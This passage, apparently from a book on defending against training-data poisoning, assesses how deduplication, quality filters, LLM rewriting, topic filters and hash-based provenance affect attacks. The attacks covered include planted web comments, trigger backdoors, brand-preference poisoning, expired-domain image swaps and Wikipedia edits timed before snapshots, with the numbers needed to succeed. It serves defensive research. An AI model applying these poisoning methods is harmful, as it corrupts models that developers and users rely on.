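*The FineWeb Datasets* reports using 14 bands of 8 hashes, where two pages match if they agree on every hash in at least one band. For two pages with a similarity of 0.8, a given band agrees with probability 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.168. The probability that no band agrees is 0.832¹⁴ ≈ 0.076, so the pages match about 92% of the time. Olmo 3 uses 26 bands of 11 hashes, and Lee and colleagues used 450 bands of 20.

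| Similarity s | 14 bands of 8 | 26 bands of 11 | 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 1% | 0.04% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 41% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 90% | 99.5% |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

More hashes make the cut-off sharper but require more computation. Olmo 3 and Lee et al. also compared the matching pages directly to discard false matches.

### Repeated passages and repeated meanings

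Two pages can share a long passage and still differ in most of their text. To find such passages, Lee and colleagues used a suffix array, the alphabetical index described in the chapter on triggers. A single pass through the index finds every sequence of at least 50 tokens that occurs more than once. *GneissWeb* (2025) applies this method to FineWeb, where many repeated passages had remained after MinHash, and keeps only the first occurrence of each. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an earlier corpus from the Allen Institute, instead compares whole paragraphs and removes the 18.7% that were exact repeats or empty.

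Semantic deduplication looks for texts with the same meaning but different wording. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) describes the best-known method, SemDeDup, which computes an embedding for each text, groups the embeddings with k-means, and removes texts that are too similar to another in the same group. Splitting a corpus into 1,000 equal groups cuts the number of comparisons about a thousandfold. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) used 1,000 groups for a corpus about manufacturing, where MinHash and SemDeDup together removed about 80% of the documents.

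*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) examined 128,408 pairs of training texts and test questions. Pairs with more similar embeddings were more likely to be duplicates in meaning, but similarity was an imperfect guide. A similarity threshold low enough to catch most paraphrases would probably also remove unpoisoned texts on the same subject.

### The same comment on 250 pages

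Suppose an attacker posts the same 37-word comment, about the average length in the simulations by Graf and colleagues, on 250 unrelated pages. With the comment, each page has 1,000 words and therefore 996 five-word sequences, 33 of which lie within the comment. The similarity of any two pages is

s = 33 / (996 + 996 − 33) ≈ 0.017.

With FineWeb's settings, two such pages have about a 9 in 100 trillion chance of matching, and the chance that any two of the 250 match is about 3 in a billion. Consistent with this, Graf and colleagues found that document-level deduplication did not affect the survival of planted comments. Embeddings of whole pages are unlikely to do better, since the comment makes up less than 4% of each page.

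Removing repeated passages could catch the comment if the minimum length is short enough. The comment's 37 English words come to roughly 50 tokens, about the minimum that Lee and colleagues chose. Olmo 3's developers removed only repeated sequences of at least 500 bytes, about twice the length of the comment. Dolma's paragraph method would catch the comment if it formed its own paragraph and its wording never changed. A shorter minimum length would catch more comments, but also more quotations, addresses and bylines. Lee and colleagues warn that such a filter may delete the author's credit and leave the text.

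Such a filter could have greatly affected the brand-preference experiments of Graf and colleagues, who added their poison to a corpus that had already been filtered. They repeated the same 40 texts for each pair of companies to reach the chosen share of the training data. Their largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even at the lowest poisoned share, 0.001%, it must have trained on each text about 260 times, assuming 50 tokens per text. Perfect removal of repeated passages would have left one copy of each. The experiments don't show whether 40 single copies would have changed the model's preferences.

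### Whether an attacker has to repeat text

Deduplication limits an attack only if the attacker needs many copies of the same text. The table shows what each method would probably catch in four cases.

| Poisoned pages | Page hashes | MinHash | Repeated passages | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One article copied to many sites | Identical copies only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One template with different names filled in | No | Usually | Long unchanged parts | Usually |
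| One comment on unrelated pages | No | No | If it is long enough | No |
| Different texts that share a short trigger | No | No | No | No |

MinHash is good at detecting copied articles. Lee and colleagues found that 13.6% of the examples in RealNews, a corpus of news articles, were near-duplicates, often because several sites had published the same story with a slightly different opening. MinHash also detects much templated spam, such as a pair of examples they found in C4 that advertised flights in the same words but with different cities and months.

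In the last case, deduplication removes almost nothing. If 250 pages contain the word "marmalade" followed by different random characters, and have nothing else in common, they share no five-word sequence and their similarity is zero. The gibberish backdoor doesn't need any repeated text apart from the trigger. An attacker who wants to spread an opinion doesn't need repeated text either, since a language model can word each text differently.

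Deduplication also can't be used to identify poison, even when it stops an attack. Suppose 250 identical poisoned pages enter the Olmo 3 pipeline. Exact deduplication removes 249 of them, a true positive rate of 99.6%, but it removes about 26 billion pages in total, so its precision is about 1 in 100 million. The page it keeps is also poisoned. The attack will probably fail because one page is too few, but the developer won't know there was an attack.

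### Which copies remain

Deduplication often leaves several copies of a page. FineWeb's developers first deduplicated across all 96 of its web snapshots, which removed up to 90% of the data in the oldest ones. To their surprise, a model trained on this data was hardly better than one trained without deduplication. In one old snapshot, the text they kept was worse than the text they removed, with more advertisements and keyword lists. They therefore deduplicated each snapshot separately, which gave much better models. With this method, a page that stays online unchanged can appear in FineWeb up to 96 times.

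Olmo 3's developers removed exact copies across the whole corpus, but used MinHash to remove near-duplicates separately within each of 32 parts. If 250 nearly identical pages were spread over these parts at random, about 32 would remain, one in each part. Since 100 pages were too few to plant the gibberish backdoor, deduplication would still have stopped that attack.

Some developers deliberately preserve the effect of copying. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, keeps one page from each group of near-duplicates and gives it more weight the larger the group was, up to a cap. This is sensible because people tend to copy text they find worth reading, but the weighting also lets an attacker gain influence by copying.

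Which copy remains also matters. Suppose two long articles about a lighthouse are identical except that one gives its height as 30 metres and the other as 40. MinHash will almost certainly match them. FineWeb keeps one at random, while Olmo 3 keeps the one with the latest crawl date, and neither rule favours the true height. The pipeline in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) ranks pages by source and quality and removes the lower-ranked copy. That seems safer if the ranking reflects how trustworthy the sources are.

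### Near-duplicates that add up in training

Copies that differ too much for a filter to match can still reinforce each other during training. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted made-up 100-token passages into books and fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on those books. They tested how well the model's predictions distinguished passages in its training data from new ones. The AUC was 0.59 after one copy of a passage, 0.90 after ten exact copies, and 0.87 after ten slightly different copies.

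The team published a later version of this work in January 2026. Near-duplicates in which 10% of the text differs have 60% to 80% of the effect that exact copies have on memorisation, according to Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026). Near-duplicates are also common in ordinary data. In The Pile, an older pretraining corpus, almost 30% of the repeated sequences that Shilov and colleagues collected also had at least one slightly altered version.

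Larger models may also combine texts that share no wording. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) translated 1,000 English web texts into Chinese, French and German and compared each text's gradients with those of its translations. In weak models, the gradients were often no more alike than those of two unrelated English texts, but in more capable models they were clearly more alike. A translation therefore acts more like a second copy as models become more capable.

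The same study searched 192 million already deduplicated documents. As expected, the average document's nearest neighbour was more similar to it in larger samples. Beyond about ten million documents, however, similarity rose much faster than expected from the trend in small samples. In a corpus written by language models, this faster rise began at about a tenth of that size.

These results suggest that the effects of 250 paraphrases or translations of one false claim could add up in a large model even if no filter matched them. The evidence is indirect, because Shilov and colleagues measured memorisation and Kazdan and colleagues measured gradients, and neither team planted a behaviour. Developers know about this gap in their filters. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a search for benchmark questions in training data and acknowledges that the search can't find paraphrased or translated questions.

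### Repetition in fine-tuning sets

A fine-tuning set is small enough to compare every example with every other. The examples in Tülu 3 form about 440 billion pairs, which a computer checking a billion pairs a second would compare in just over seven minutes. Some developers already do this while building a dataset. *ELTEX* (2025) compares the embedding of each new synthetic example with those of all existing ones and keeps the example only if none is too similar.

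Repeated prompts are a weak sign of poison, since many users ask the same things. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that 5.8% of 13,197 real prompts from WildChat were exact duplicates, or 31% when MinHash also counted near-duplicates. Repeated responses to different prompts are more suspicious. Some are innocent, such as a standard refusal or a one-word answer, but a developer can list the most frequent responses and read them in an afternoon.

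Deleting duplicates does not remove poisoned examples that share only a single line. If 250 different bread recipes end with the same bakery link, no two are near-duplicates, so all 250 remain. Counting repeated lines would find the link, and the TF-IDF clusters described in the chapter on outliers use the same repetition.

Developers should also count duplicates before deleting them, because deduplication can hide repetition from later detectors, as it seems to have done in Furukawa and Oprea's test. The software behind *Fine PT-PT Web* can instead keep every copy and label it with its group and the group's size, which would avoid the problem. A developer could then inspect the largest groups in a fine-tuning set before deciding what to delete.

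## Quality filters and rewriting of web text

A poisoned page that resembles no other page passes deduplication, but quality filters may still remove it before training. Developers use these filters to discard most of what a crawler collects because it is too short, too repetitive, in the wrong language or badly written. The filters are not designed to find poison, though they could remove much of it if poisoned text tends to be low quality.

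### From a crawled page to a training document

Take a blog post about a driving holiday in Brittany, with a planted comment underneath that praises Citroën. Ettinger and colleagues describe the steps that such a page would go through in the Olmo 3 pipeline:

1. A program called Resiliparse extracts the readable text from the page's HTML code and drops menus and similar clutter.
2. Rules remove pages from a blocklist of spam and adult sites, then pages that are too short or too long, have too many symbols or too few letters, contain a lot of internal repetition, or use common spam phrases.
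3. A small classifier identifies the language, and only English pages stay. Further rules check individual sentences.
4. Deduplication removes copies.
5. One classifier assigns each remaining page to one of 24 topics, such as politics, and another gives it a quality score.
6. The team ranks the pages within each topic by quality, divides them into 20 equal bands and decides how often to use each band.

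The rules and the language filter together removed 84.6% of the documents. After deduplication, 9.7 billion documents were left, and at most a third of those went into the final mix.

The team ranks pages within each topic, so it compares the holiday post with other travel pages and not with physics lectures. In its example of the last step, the team drops the lowest-scoring 40% of pages and includes each page in the top 5% seven times, the most it allows. A poisoned page with a high score would therefore get extra weight. If 36 such pages each appeared seven times, the model would read poisoned pages 252 times, though it is unclear whether a model learns as much from seven readings of one page as from seven different pages.

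### What the quality score measures

A quality classifier learns to distinguish good text from ordinary text using examples of each. For the good examples, Ettinger and colleagues used three collections of instructions and chatbot conversations (OpenHermes-2.5, UltraChat and WildChat) and ELI5, a set of Reddit questions with plain-language answers. The ordinary examples were 30 gigabytes of web text. The score therefore measures how much a page's wording resembles a helpful answer to a question, not whether the page is true or who wrote it.

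The classifier behind FineWeb-Edu, which *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes as an option for an earlier Olmo model, scores pages from 0 to 5 for academic topics and polished content. A clear, well-organised article that gives the wrong height for a lighthouse could still score well.

The Olmo 3 classifier uses fastText, a method simple enough to run on billions of pages. Roughly, it gives each word a number and averages them over the whole page:

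q = σ(b + (1/n) Σᵢ aᵢ),

where n is the number of words, aᵢ measures how typical word i is of the good pile, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1.

A short comment barely changes a page's score, because the score depends on the average over all the page's words. Suppose b is zero and the holiday post has 963 words with an average of 2, which gives a score of 0.88. The comment adds 37 words with an average of −10, so on its own it would score 0.00005. The average for the whole page is (963 · 2 − 37 · 10)/1,000 ≈ 1.56, and the score falls only to 0.83. Whether the filter keeps a short comment therefore depends mostly on the rest of the page.

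### Whether poison is bad text

The hope that these filters protect pretraining data rests on four premises:

- Poisoned text is of low quality.
- The rules and the classifier detect that particular kind of low quality.
- The poison makes up enough of the page to affect the result.
- So few poisoned pages pass that the attack fails.

All four are plausible for the gibberish backdoor. A document full of random characters has too many symbols, doesn't look like English and doesn't resemble a helpful answer. Souly and colleagues mixed their poisoned documents directly into the training data, so their experiments don't show how many a filter would have caught.

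For the Citroën comment, the first three premises look weak. Its wording is ordinary, nothing in it should lower its score from a classifier trained on explanatory answers, and it makes up less than 4% of the page. The most effective documents in the agent experiments of Hu, Hu and colleagues also read like normal technical prose. Finding out whether enough of these pages pass the filters to matter requires measurement, and until recently nobody studying pretraining poison had tracked it through a full set of filters.

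### Planted comments on real pages

In July 2026, Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl snapshot for signs of comment software. To avoid posting anything on real websites, they took stored copies of pages with comments and replaced the comments with poisoned question-and-answer pairs. They then ran the pages through Resiliparse and the filters from the Olmo 3 pipeline. The table gives the share that passed each stage, out of those that had passed the previous stage.

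| Stage | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| Page passes the rules | 28.8% |
| Page passes the language filter | 40.4% |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |
| All stages | 0.13% |

The rates for the rules, the language filter and the quality classifier multiply to 5.5%, the share of extracted comments that survived filtering.

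Quality filters can remove most poisoned pages without being good detectors of poisoning. In tests by Graf and colleagues, filters removed 94.5% of pages with planted comments and 92.8% of pages with their original comments, which was not a significant difference. At these rates, if one comment page in 1,000 was poisoned before filtering, about one in 1,300 would be poisoned afterwards. Survival also did not rise significantly when the team had a language model revise the planted comments in response to the filters. This is what one would expect if the rest of the page mostly determines whether it survives.

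Pages with comments also passed the filters at a rate similar to that of the rest of the web. About 11.6% passed both the rules and the language filter, compared with 15.4% of all pages in the Olmo 3 project. A page in French fails the language filter regardless of its comments.

The filters still make an attack more laborious, because the number of poisoned documents that survive matters more than their share of the corpus. If each page has probability p of entering the corpus, an attacker must try about n/p pages to get n documents in. For 250 documents, that means the 190,000 pages mentioned in an earlier chapter, compared with about 10,000 without filters.

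The estimate of 190,000 counts pages picked at random, and only about 6,400 of them would have a comment section. However, the team assumed that an attacker could post on every page with comments. In a larger sample of 372,883 such pages, only 23% let visitors post without an account. An attacker who could use only those would have to try more than 800,000 random pages. Moderators and spam filters would also block some comments, but the team couldn't measure how many because it simulated the attack on stored pages.

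Advertising networks also put strangers' text on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl. About 93% of the slots were empty, because a browser fills them only when it runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl stores the page before that happens. When the team loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the advertisements appeared, but in separate frames whose text the crawler couldn't read. None of the text it could read came from an advertiser. The pipeline therefore reliably keeps out poisoned advertisements, although it wasn't designed to.

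All these figures come from a single pipeline, and a laboratory with its own crawler and filters might get quite different ones.

### Rewriting pages with a language model

Some developers now use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects poisoned text. They inserted four kinds of poison into pages that had already passed the filters, split each page into passages of at most 225 words, and prompted GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase every passage in the style of Wikipedia.

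| Planted text | What the team looked for afterwards | Pages on which it survived |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger followed by random characters | Both the trigger and the characters | 1.2% |
| Trigger followed by a repeated question | Word-for-word repetition | 1.0% |
| Trigger with a harmful answer | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Trigger with a harmful answer | The harmful content | 70.0% |
| Claim that one company is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

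Rewriting almost eliminates poison that depends on exact characters. If 250 pages with the gibberish backdoor were rewritten, about three would still contain the poison. To end up with 250 poisoned pages, an attacker who relied on comments would have to try to comment on some 16 million pages, well beyond the million that Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could reach. This estimate assumes that the earlier filters treat gibberish no worse than ordinary comments, which favors the attacker.

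For a preference between brands, rewriting raises the number only from 190,000 pages to about 290,000. A good paraphrase keeps the meaning of a text, and here the meaning is the poison. Rewriting may even improve the style of a badly written claim. (The threshold of 250 comes from the gibberish backdoor, so the number needed to plant a preference could be very different.)

Most of the harmful answers survived but their trigger disappeared, which leaves ordinary harmful text and no backdoor. This text could still make the model a little more willing to comply with harmful requests, but safety training addresses that behaviour directly. The trigger in these tests was a meaningless string, and the other triggers the team tried survived about as often or less often. A topic used as a trigger has no fixed string to remove, so it would probably survive much as the claims did.

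Rewriting takes a lot of computation. The model must read every page and write a new one, which takes about two thirds as many operations as training a model of the same size on that page. Ettinger and colleagues used rewritten text only in midtraining, where the corpus is far smaller. Rewritten maths pages improved scores on maths tests considerably, but most of the rewritten sets in another public collection did worse than natural text, so the team left those out.

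Rewriting could also make false claims look more authoritative. In one of their sets, GPT-4o-mini turned posts and comments from academically relevant Reddit forums into multiple-choice questions, which make up 5.9% of the midtraining mix. If the model treated a commenter's false claim as true, a casual remark would become the correct answer to a question. There is no sign that this happened, but a rewriting model that doesn't check facts can't prevent it.

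### What the planted preferences did to models

For an attack to work, the planted text must get into the corpus and then change the behaviour of the model trained on it. The brand-preference experiments of Graf and colleagues, described in the first chapter, tested the second step on models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters trained on Olmo 3's web data. Clean models preferred the statement that favoured the planted company close to 50% of the time. The table gives the rise in that preference above a clean model of the same size, in percentage points, before and after fine-tuning on clean chat and safety data.

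| Parameters | 0.001% poison, before | After | 0.1% poison, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

The preference is clear before fine-tuning. Afterwards, very little of it remains in the two largest models, and what remains may be due to chance. The test used only 20 statements per pair of companies, and in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a hundred times more poison made almost no difference to the final result.

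These runs used poison written as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a simple rule could find. The team also tried a version without the user and assistant labels. It worked just as well before fine-tuning, but afterwards its effect in the two largest models was 0.1 and −0.3 points. If that pattern holds, fine-tuning most completely removes the effect of the poison that is hardest to filter out. However, the differences between versions are small and might be due to chance.

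When 0.001% of the training data is poisoned, larger models seem more vulnerable before fine-tuning. But the larger models also had more training data, so the largest was trained on 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest. The trend could come from the number of poisoned texts rather than model size.

Fine-tuning may not solve the problem. In earlier experiments with models of up to 7 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues could still measure planted preferences for products after fine-tuning and preference training. The two teams used different training data and tests, and nobody has worked out which difference explains the conflicting results.

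The results of Graf and colleagues suggest that if an attacker tried a million pages, about 1,300 comments, or some 65,000 tokens, would reach the corpus. In Dolma 3 Mix, that is about one token in 90 million, roughly a thousandth of the lowest share in their training experiments. The number of tokens is nevertheless close to what the 150-million-parameter model was trained on at that lowest share, when its preference rose by 4.7 points. It is unknown whether 1,300 comments would have any such effect on a model trained on trillions of tokens. The same corpus would also contain many sincere opinions about Citroën and Renault.

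### Filters for chosen topics

A developer worried about one subject can filter documents by subject instead of by quality. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this for knowledge related to biological weapons. The team had a language model compile a list of technical terms and checked every document against it. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stayed in the corpus without further review. The rest went to a classifier the team had trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents, including many on harmless biology.

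This arrangement takes little computation, under 1% of that needed for training, because the slower classifier runs on less than a tenth of the corpus. For the main pretraining stage, the team used only the word list and removed every document it flagged, 8.42% of the total. In the smaller final stage, where they compared both versions, the classifier cleared nearly half of the documents that the list alone would have removed.

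The resulting 6.9-billion-parameter models did poorly on questions about the filtered subject but matched unfiltered models on everything else the team tested. When the team fine-tuned them on 300 million tokens of text about the subject, the models still learned little about it. However, the filter can't stop a model from using information that a user puts in the prompt.

A topic filter avoids the problem of the two identical lighthouse pages, because a developer who doesn't want a model to know about a subject at all can remove pages about it without having to tell the planted ones from the sincere ones. It can also make some backdoors less dangerous, since a trigger that unlocks harmful answers is less useful to an attacker if the model never learned those answers.

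Filtering is much less useful against planted attitudes than against planted knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, from tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere. In 2025, two other groups filtered toxic and harmful text out of pretraining data, and after safety training their models were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models may need some examples of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it.

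Unlike natural tendencies, planted ones may come from a few hundred documents, and removing those documents would presumably remove the tendency. But the developer doesn't know which topic the attacker chose, and can't drop every page about cars, religion and politics to be safe.

As a further safeguard, the same team tried to teach the models false facts about the filtered subject. It had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write false versions of 24,453 documents on the subject and mixed them into the final stage of training. This didn't work, and the models often scored higher on the test afterwards, perhaps because the false documents made them more familiar with the vocabulary. The team suspects that the falsehoods didn't form a coherent picture, because Claude had altered each document separately. So even people with full control over the training data can find it hard to teach a model falsehoods about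 a whole field. A single false claim, repeated consistently, may well be easier to plant.

### Medical falsehoods

A model that answers medical questions has to train on medical text, so its developers can't use a topic filter to exclude that text. In January 2025, Alber and colleagues published a study in *Nature Medicine* on medical misinformation in training data. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, they put misinformation into 0.001% of a model's training data, and harmful answers to test prompts rose by 4.8%. The model's scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, quotes the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann as saying that the underlying weakness is language models' heavy reliance on unverified training data.

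A quality filter offers little protection against well-written false text. A false article about a drug can have the same structure, vocabulary and calm tone as a true one, and a classifier that favors academic topics and polished content might well rank both near the top.

Alber and colleagues therefore checked the model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations such as which drug treats which disease. The check caught 91.9% of harmful answers. Its F1 score of 85.7% implies a precision of about 80%, so about one in five of the answers it flagged was a false alarm.

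This method checks finished answers, and a developer would face further difficulties in applying it to web pages. The database covers only established relations, so a page about a new discovery would look as suspicious as a page about an invented one. The check would also flag many honest mistakes, although the developer would lose little by discarding those. It also works only for claims that a database could record, such as the heights of lighthouses, and not for matters of opinion, such as which carmaker's cars are more comfortable.

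### The case for looser filters

Developers filter web text mainly because it improves their models for a given amount of computation. That reason may be weaker than it seemed. In May 2026, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared filtered and unfiltered data when computation is no object. For each dataset D, they looked for

L\*(D) = min over M and N of the loss,

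where M is the number of parameters and N the number of training steps. In other words, they asked how good a model the data could produce at best, however long the training took.

One study made five filtered versions of a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. The mildest filter kept 50.4% of the tokens, and the strictest, which included a quality classifier, kept 2.1%. Small models did best on filtered data, but models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version when trained for long enough.

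Adding documents made of random strings, or real web pages with their words shuffled, made small models worse. Larger models nearly caught up with those trained on the original sample, and the shuffled pages eventually made them better. A shuffled page still contains information about which words occur together, such as "Paris" and "France".

Mohri and colleagues predict that training on a full pool of 240 trillion tokens could give better results than training on a filtered version at around 10³⁰ operations. The larger Olmo 3 model took about 10²⁴, a million times fewer, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. On this evidence, developers are unlikely to abandon their filters soon, but they may loosen them as they train with more compute.

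Removing the rules, the language filter and the quality classifier would leave a defender worse off, because about 18 times as many planted comments would reach the corpus. Unfiltered data also helped only after many passes over the same data, so a model would train on each poisoned page repeatedly.

The team found robustness only to noise. Random strings scattered through a corpus don't follow any particular word, so the model learns nothing from them that it could use in a normal conversation. In a gibberish backdoor, the random characters always follow the trigger, and the model learns this regularity. Mohri and colleagues think rubbish does larger models so little harm because these models are good at keeping different kinds of text apart. That skill may also help them confine a planted behaviour to the trigger.

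The team acknowledges that harmful data could in principle exist, such as false text that looks exactly like good text, and reports that Common Crawl doesn't contain large amounts of it. This is reassuring about average performance, but much less so about poisoning, because 250 documents can be enough to poison a model.

### Quality filters on a fine-tuning set

The Olmo 3 quality classifier would be nearly useless for finding poisoned examples in a fine-tuning set. It learned to tell chatbot conversations from web pages, and a fine-tuning set consists mostly of chatbot conversations, so almost every example would get a high score whether or not it was poisoned. WildChat even supplied both good examples for the classifier and prompts for fine-tuning.

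Quality rules written for web pages would remove good examples from a fine-tuning set. One common rule requires a text to contain at least two very frequent English words, such as "the" and "of". The answer "Madrid", a correct line of Python and a translation into Welsh would all fail it. A minimum length would remove short answers of every kind.

A developer needs a classifier made for the purpose. In *Tucano 2 Cool*, Corrêa, Sen and colleagues (2026) built separate classifiers for their Portuguese models. Two score web text for educational value and toxicity, and another scores how well a response fits its instruction. The last kind would probably give low scores to garbled answers and to responses that don't match their prompts. It would have no basis for giving a low score to a good bread recipe with a link at the end, or to a helpful answer that favors one carmaker.

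Discarding the lowest-scoring data also achieves less at this stage. Suppose a set of 50,000 examples contains 250 poisoned ones that score no worse than the rest. If the developer drops the lowest 40%, about 150 poisoned examples remain, several times the number that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. To leave only ten, the developer would have to discard 96% of the set.

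## Checking where data came from

The methods in the earlier chapters examine a text's content or its effect on a model. They can't distinguish two identical pages about a lighthouse when only one writer meant to mislead, because the pages differ only in their history. Provenance is the record of that history: where data came from, who could write to it and whether it has changed since.

Take the travel blog with the planted comment about Citroën. A provenance record can answer three questions about that page:

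- Is this the same page that the dataset's maker originally collected?
- Who could have written it? The blogger wrote the post, but a stranger may have written the comment.
- When did the text change?

A developer can have clear answers to all three questions and still not know whether the comment is malicious. Someone may have added it recently just because he likes his car. But the developer can use the answers to see where an attacker could have got in and to limit how much any one person can plant.

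### Pages that change hands

Some datasets are lists of web addresses. LAION-400M, for instance, lists 408 million images with captions, and users have to download the images from the original sites. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that these sites can change after the list is published. If a domain's owner stops paying for it, someone else can buy it and put a different image at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's maker and its later users see different content.

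The team looked up every domain in several image datasets and checked which expired domains were for sale. The table shows five of these datasets, and its last column gives a lower bound on the share of images that a buyer with $1,000 could control.

| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% |
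| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 million | 0.09% | 0.01% |

For $60 a year, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 41,000. Some attacks need far fewer. Researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of the dataset and trained a model on it, and the model gave a chosen picture the wrong label 60% of the time. Older datasets tend to be more exposed, but new ones can be vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and some of its domains had already expired by the day it was released.

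The attack affects only people who download the images after the domain changes owners. To find out whether anyone was still downloading them, the team bought six domains from each dataset, served no images from them, and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned.

Most text for language models reaches developers as stored copies. Common Crawl, for example, saves the pages it visits, so developers who use its archive don't return to the live sites. An expired domain is still a risk, because its new owner can publish new pages for the crawler to collect on its next visit. But everyone who downloads that archive gets the same poisoned page.

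### Edits timed before a snapshot

Developers train on periodic copies of Wikipedia. If a false sentence is online when the copying program reaches its article, it stays in that copy even if editors remove it from the site within minutes, as they usually do with vandalism.

Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could predict when a Wikipedia article would be copied. When they studied the English Wikipedia, the copying started on the 1st and 20th of each month and went through the articles in a fixed order over nearly a day. The team could estimate when an article would be copied to within about an hour, and about 32% of reversions took longer than that. After allowing for edits made too late or undone too soon, they calculated that malicious edits could end up in the copies of at least 6.5% of articles. They worked from 18 months of public edit history and made no edits themselves.

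Carlini and colleagues examined 35 smaller, non-English Wikipedias and found that 22 were easier to poison than the English one. They estimated that an attacker could poison between 0.95% and 25.3% of articles, depending on the language. These estimates are based on the timing of edits and snapshots, and they expect that limits on editing speed and bans on abusive accounts would keep a real attacker well below them. Multilingual datasets also tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English ones do.

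Two changes to the copying process would help. The program could visit articles in random order, so that an attacker has to keep a false edit online for much longer. If editors take Δ hours on average to find vandalism and the copying takes T hours, the share of articles protected is roughly

1 − Δ/T.

With Δ = 2.5 and T = 24, this is about 90%. The estimate assumes that the attacker doesn't restore the edit from another account.

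Alternatively, Wikipedia could make the copy, wait a day before releasing it, and apply any corrections trusted editors make in the meantime. According to the edit history, editors undo about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would cut the number left in the copy by a factor of five. Neither change helps if the false sentence is plausible enough that editors leave it in.

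### What a hash can catch

The defence against changed pages is a cryptographic hash. It works like the hashes developers use to find duplicate pages, except that making a different file with the same hash is practically impossible. The dataset's maker publishes a hash H(x) for each item x. When a user downloads x′ from the listed address, the software computes H(x′) and discards the item if H(x′) differs from H(x).

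Comparing each item's hash with the one the dataset's maker computed catches every item that someone has since replaced, but it also discards many harmless ones. Carlini and colleagues had an original copy of CC-3M from 2018, with 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million of these were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. Websites had resized, cropped or recompressed the other 1.8 million. If nearly all of those changes were harmless, the check has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of about 62%. A looser hash that ignores small changes would keep more images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match it.

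A hash protects users only if their software checks it. Two older face datasets in the study already came with hashes, but nearly all the popular download programs didn't check them.

After the team warned the maintainers, six of the ten datasets in the original study began publishing hashes of their images. The team also added an optional check to img2dataset, the program that had made about three quarters of the requests the team logged. But three large datasets that appeared in 2023, after the first version of the paper, had no hashes. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the timing problem with Wikipedia's snapshots. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (May 2025), issued jointly with other security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, still described the snapshots as happening at known times and recommended the same two changes.

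A hash can't catch text that was already poisoned when somebody first collected it. If a page gave the wrong height for a lighthouse on the day of the crawl, its hash will still match, which shows only that the false height reached the developer unaltered. According to the NSA guidance, this is normal for web crawls, which have no trusted original to compare with. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, likewise recommends hashes as a basic check on downloads, and warns that finding poison within a large corpus may be very difficult.

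### Comments, open forms and older copies

For web text, asking who could have written a passage is more useful. Graf and colleagues end their study of planted comments with three proposals for developers. They did not test these proposals, but their measurements and those of Carlini and colleagues give some idea of what each would achieve.

The program that extracts text from a page could remove comments or filter them separately. A short comment hardly affects the score of a long page, and separate filters would solve that problem. A fluent comment might still get a good score, so only removal would stop every attack through comments. But removal would also discard a lot of useful text that people write in comments and forums, such as the Reddit answers used to train Olmo 3's quality classifier.

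**Giving less weight to pages that anyone can write on.** Counts by Graf and colleagues imply that about 0.8% of crawled pages allow anonymous comments. A developer could drop all of these pages and lose less text than many routine filters remove. But this would also discard bloggers' own writing, and it would not stop attackers who register accounts.

Website owners could deal with much of this themselves. WordPress, a program for running websites, accounts for 79% of the pages in the study that were open to anonymous comments. When the researchers set up their own WordPress site with default settings, it let people comment without an account. Changing that default could do more than a filter at any one laboratory, because it would protect everyone who trains on the web.

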